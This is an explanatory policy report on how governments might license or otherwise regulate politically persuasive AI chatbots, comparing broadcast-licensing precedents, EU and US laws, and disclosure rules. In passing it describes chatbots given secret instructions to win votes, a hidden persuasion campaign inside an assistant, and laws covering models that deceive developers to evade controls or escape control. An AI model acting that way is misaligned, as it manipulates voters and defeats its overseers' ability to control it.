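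Outside China, India has come closest to requiring chatbots to get permission because of what they might tell people. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. On 23 February the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that the answer violated India's internet rules.

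On 1 March India's technology ministry sent platforms an advisory that required companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. With a general election due to begin in April, it also required platforms to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. Almost any language model could count as unreliable, and the advisory did not specify how to apply for permission, which tests a model had to pass or how long a decision would take.

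After the industry protested, Chandrasekhar said the requirement was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the need for permission and asked companies to label models that might give unreliable answers.

The timing suggests that the Gemini answer contributed to the advisory, but the ministry was also worried about deepfakes and had already sent platforms an advisory about them in December 2023. The permission rule had an uncertain legal basis and was dropped too quickly to show how officials would have used it. Still, the episode shows that a government may move quickly from disliking one answer to demanding approval for a whole class of models.

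India has not returned to the idea of licensing AI. In November 2025 the government published AI guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures, and it saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. Rules that took effect in February 2026 require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. The government therefore has considerable power over AI content without requiring licences.

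### Who chooses the regulators

A government decided RCTV's case and a group of legislators decided ABS-CBN's, so neither broadcaster had an independent regulator to protect it at that point. Hungary had an independent regulator on paper, the Media Council. Parliament elected its members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, which should have forced the parties to compromise, but Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority and could fill every seat alone. Critics said the council was full of Orbán loyalists, according to Courthouse News.

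Moldova's parliament had also considered a two-thirds rule but adopted a simple majority, as Lemmens and colleagues noted. The regulator's members served staggered terms, so a new government could not replace them all at once. Six of the nine members in 2012 had taken office before the Communists lost power, and the European Court treated this as evidence of independence. The dissenters were less convinced, because the European Commission was still urging Moldova that year to make the regulator fully independent.

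Germany relies less on parliamentary majorities and keeps broadcasting supervision at a distance from the state partly by giving many seats on the supervisory councils to churches, trade unions and other groups. In 2014 the constitutional court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the governing bodies of ZDF, a public broadcaster. An AI regulator could use a similar limit, but someone would still have to decide which groups deserved seats, including whether to give any to AI companies, which would surely ask for them.

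British ministers appoint Ofcom's chair, so Ofcom is closer to government than the German rule would allow. Boris Johnson reportedly favoured Paul Dacre, a former newspaper editor, for the post. After an interview panel judged Dacre unsuitable, the government restarted its search in 2021, but he eventually withdrew. Britain's better record probably owes something to its courts and political habits as well as to Ofcom's legal design.

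In a 2013 comparative study, the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that regulatory agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. The rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change also mattered. The same appointment rule can therefore give much weaker protection in a country where one party controls every institution.

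### Criteria, penalties and time to appeal

Clear written criteria are necessary, but they can also be misused. In Meltex v. Armenia, the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a television company that had been refused a licence seven times. A1+, the company's own news outlet, reported that the court found the refusals unlawful. The licensing body did not have to explain its decisions, so neither the company nor a court could tell whether it had acted fairly.

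Klubrádió had the opposite problem, a rule against repeated infringements so clear that it helped the Media Council present its refusal as a routine application of the law. An AI law that automatically cancelled a licence after two late test reports would have the same weakness, even if its persuasion threshold were fair. The regulator should have to show that a fault was serious, and the company should have a chance to correct it.

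Graduated penalties help for a similar reason, but only if the final decision is proportionate. Klubrádió had already paid fines for its missing reports when the Media Council used the same faults as grounds for refusing to renew its licence. NIT's penalties increased over several years, but even its largest fines were trivial compared with closure. A chatbot provider could instead face a substantial fine, then a temporary ban on political persuasion, and only then the loss of its licence.

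The most valuable safeguard may be the right to continue operating during an appeal. ABC's stations had a similar right while the FCC reviewed their licences. The Moldovan courts refused NIT's request to suspend the revocation of its licence, partly because they thought a suspension would prejudge the case. RCTV and Klubrádió eventually won before international courts, but by then they had presumably lost most of their audiences.

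If a regulator found a chatbot secretly influencing voters a week before an election, this safeguard could make its decision on the persuasion licence pointless by leaving the chatbot running for months during an appeal. The dissenters' exception for serious and imminent threats could cover such a case, but a government could also claim an emergency whenever a chatbot criticised it before a vote. Requiring a judge to rule within two or three days would be a better protection than letting the regulator decide what is urgent.

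### When a later government removes the protection

Parliament can undo all of these safeguards if an ordinary law created them. In Hungary, Orbán's government rewrote the media laws in 2010. The country fell from 23rd place that year to 74th in 2026 in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index, according to The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). The index covers much more than the regulator, the Media Council, so the council was only part of the cause. The government denied putting pressure on the media.

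The government that replaced Orbán's has used the same power for a better purpose. In June 2026 parliament voted 145–39 to end all Media Council members' terms early (Telex, *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media*, 2026). Future members will be chosen through open competitions based on professional qualifications (Sorbán, *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*, 2026). Parliament elected Polyák and six other members in September (Euronews, *Gábor Polyák przewodniczącym węgierskiej Rady Mediów*, 2026).

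The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) welcomed the law as a step towards freeing the regulator from politics, but noted that parliament had passed it in 11 days without public consultation. In Klubrádió's *Majtényi*, the former data protection commissioner László Majtényi warned that the new system could still allow political influence in unlucky circumstances. Removing loyalists may have been the only way to make the council independent, but it also gave the next government a precedent for removing Polyák.

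International courts can make it harder for governments to remove regulators. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending a data protection commissioner's term early during a reorganisation. An American AI regulator would have no comparable court above the national ones. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, although the law creating the agency allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

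## Open-weight models and the alternatives to a licence

Even an independent regulator with fair rules can enforce a licence only against people it can find. Engineers can locate a radio station by tracing its signal. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can alter it, run it on a private computer and send voters text that carries no reliable sign of its origin. Most alternatives to a licence regulate what companies and campaigns do with persuasive AI, without requiring permission to run it.

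### Where a licence could still bind

Hackenburg and colleagues made an open-weight model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o by training a second model on 56,283 conversations to choose the first model's replies. A small group would need a lot of data to copy the method, but if anyone published an open version of the second model, others could use it without collecting their own data.

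A government could require developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. But it could not recall the copies afterwards, so withdrawing the licence would have almost no effect. An American licensing requirement would also not stop Alibaba from publishing new versions of Qwen in China.

Large consumer services would be much easier to license. OpenAI cannot hide a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and it has offices and revenue within a regulator's reach. But these services may not be the most persuasive. Velez and colleagues ran a hidden campaign inside an everyday assistant, and it hardly moved opinion in eight weeks.

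App stores are another possible point of control. The law that the Supreme Court upheld in *TikTok v. Garland* threatened app stores and hosting companies with large fines for carrying TikTok, which disappeared from Apple's and Google's American stores in January 2025. It returned within a month, after the Trump administration assured the companies it would not enforce the law against them. Congress could similarly bar stores from offering unlicensed chatbots, but users could still open one in a browser, and a campaign could reach voters by text message without any app.

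Cloud companies could refuse to host unlicensed persuasive systems, though they would have to examine what their customers' models were writing. But a campaign might not need cloud hosting. If a laptop generates 20 words a second and each conversation takes 614 words, the chatbots' typical output in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, it could complete almost 20,000 conversations a week, and about 50 laptops could complete a million.

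A rule would probably work best if it applied to campaigns themselves. A federal campaign in the United States must register with the Federal Election Commission and report its spending, so officials know who runs it and can ask what it bought. Foreign governments and anonymous groups would ignore such a rule, as they would a licence.

### The EU's rules on manipulation and elections

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies do not need approval, but they can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a violation.

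Unlike a persuasion threshold, the ban does not restrict honest argument, but it is weak in politics because it requires significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions health and financial interests in particular, and a regulator would struggle to show that a voter suffered such harm by choosing a different candidate.

The Act also classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. This category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvassing route. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, prepare technical documentation, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. Providers of election systems check their own compliance, so no official has to approve the launch.

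These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will not apply during France's presidential election in spring 2027.

The high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it would cover a chatbot sold to win votes but generally not an all-purpose assistant that also influences votes. A campaign that repurposed a general-purpose system to win votes could become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The same applies to open-weight models, although a campaign willing to break the law could ignore those duties.

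### Duties for services with very large audiences

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties based on audience size. They apply to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates, including risks to electoral processes, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

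OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits, publish an archive of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. This access could help research on persuasion, which has been limited because outsiders rarely see what chatbots tell people about politics in ordinary use.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled the question. If it decides that OpenAI does not, the duties could fail to cover persuasive answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web.

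The DSA also misses any campaign chatbot with fewer than 45 million users, and its enforcement can be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. OpenAI will soon also have to keep an advertising archive and give researchers access to data.

### Disclosure and political advertising

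Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to show who paid for them, which election they concern and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply. The rules could cover a party's own chatbot, but probably not an unpaid answer from a general-purpose AI assistant.

An archive also works better for a video than for a chatbot that tells each voter something different. This matters because a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

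A California law in force since 2019 forbids people to use a bot to influence a vote if they intend to mislead the voter about its artificial identity and deceive them about the content. They can comply by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. The law would therefore do little about a chatbot that is labelled as AI but does not disclose whose interests it serves. The label alone may not help voters much either, since it made almost no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

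Requiring more disclosure can raise constitutional problems. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then restricted "materially deceptive" AI content about candidates in the 120 days before an election and required a label on parody. Kohls sued, and in 2025 a federal district court struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta*. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) notes that the court rejected the disclosure requirements as well as the restrictions. Earlier in the case, the judge had objected that the label would fill the whole screen in a video like Kohls's.

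FIRE, a free-speech group, also opposes blanket warnings on chatbots. It argues that they compel speech even in harmless conversations and that existing laws already punish fraud and defamation. This is a fair objection to labelling every chatbot, but it is less convincing when a campaign has secretly instructed a chatbot to win votes, because persuading a voter usually involves neither fraud nor defamation.

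A narrower rule might survive *Kohls*. It could require the chatbot to open with one sentence naming the campaign behind it, without restricting what it argues after that. This would resemble the sponsor disclosures that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*, and it would not drown out the message as the California label did. The rule would still depend on the campaign telling the truth.

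### American laws on advanced models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report serious incidents and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, although Illinois gives them until 2028 to publish the plan.

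Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without supervision in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model that persuaded people to hand over their savings could conceivably qualify if the losses were large enough, but one that swung an election would not, because it would injure nobody and damage no property.

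The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers deception only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. The bill also bars large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the statement concerns the company's ownership, so the requirement is much closer to registration than to a licence.

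The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would replace much of this with national rules. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and counts publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. The licence it would create is for the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers. In September the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

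Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also go to court.

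Even if Congress added persuasion to these laws, the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss Hackenburg and colleagues' small model, whose original training used less than a hundredth of that amount. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also fell below the threshold, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, although it was more persuasive than Grok 3, which was above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

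Senate negotiators have considered a broader duty for developers to prevent catastrophic harm, with a power to block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, but Senator Ted Cruz described the risks as biological or nuclear, according to Stan. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

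The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats among the accord's concerns and notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation.

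The three state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the accord do not list political persuasion as a risk, and nothing public suggests the Senate draft would. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further than any of them by listing harmful manipulation.

### Comparing these rules with a licence

The table compares the main options as tools against political persuasion.

| Instrument | Speed | Resistance to political misuse | Burden on small developers | Ability to prevent harm |
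|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion licence | Slow before launch | Weak, because officials can delay or refuse permission | High, unless the law exempts them | High for systems the regulator can find |
| EU manipulation ban | In force, but cases take time | Fair, because officials must prove a violation | Low | Mostly deterrence |
| EU high-risk duties | No official decision before launch | Fairly strong | High for makers of campaign tools | Some, through the provider's own checks |
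| EU platform duties | Slow investigations | Fair, though officials judge whether safeguards are adequate | None below 45 million users | Some, on the largest services |
| Disclosure rules | Immediate | Strong if the wording is the same for everyone | Low | Some, if users learn the purpose |
| US laws on advanced models | Quick reporting of serious incidents | Little opportunity, since they do not cover persuasion | Low | None for persuasion |

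Most of the alternatives are harder to abuse than a licence because a company can operate while officials build a case against it. The Commission would find it hard to punish a company for its chatbot under the manipulation ban without identifying the technique and the harm, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

They are also generally easier on small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said the act would cover only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But that protection is a weakness when the danger comes from a campaign using a small model. Disclosure rules can cover such a campaign cheaply, since adding a sentence to a chatbot costs much less than running a persuasion experiment.

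The best argument for a licence is that it could prevent mass influence on an election, which nobody can properly undo afterwards. In January 2024, New Hampshire Democrats received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in a primary two days later. The FCC fined the consultant responsible $6 million in September. The fine may deter others, but it came too late for anyone the calls had persuaded not to vote. If a persuasive chatbot changed the result of a national election, the winner might pass laws and appoint judges long before a regulator finished its investigation.

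Remedies applied after a vote can be drastic. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu. The ruling voided millions of votes, although nobody had shown how many voters the campaign had persuaded. The country voted again in May 2025.

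A licence might not have prevented the campaign on TikTok, since TikTok would presumably have held one and the campaign worked through accounts on its service. A chatbot could also pass its test and later receive secret instructions to support a candidate. A licence prevents harm only if the dangerous behaviour appears in testing or the regulator can monitor the system after launch.

The same argument applies to the regulator's mistakes. If officials wrongly shut down a chatbot that the opposition relied on, a court could restore it after the election but could not undo the effect on the campaign. Even the FRONTIER Act's temporary orders would be dangerous if Congress extended them to persuasion, because a 45-day order could cover the last six weeks before a vote.

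France has a quicker procedure that leaves the decision to a judge. Under a 2018 law, during the three months before a national or European election, a judge can order a halt to the deliberate and massive spread of misleading claims online by artificial or automated means. The judge must rule within 48 hours. In the first case, in 2019, a Paris court refused to order the removal of an exaggerated tweet by the interior minister, partly because there was no evidence of automated spreading.

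A similar procedure for campaign chatbots could cover hidden sponsorship as well as false claims. It would work only if someone noticed the problem in time, which is difficult when each voter sees only their own conversation. Legislators could require campaigns to keep transcripts and show a judge a sample with voters' names removed. This would give the judge evidence without requiring campaigns to get the chatbot approved beforehand, but it would not help against people who run an open-weight model anonymously.
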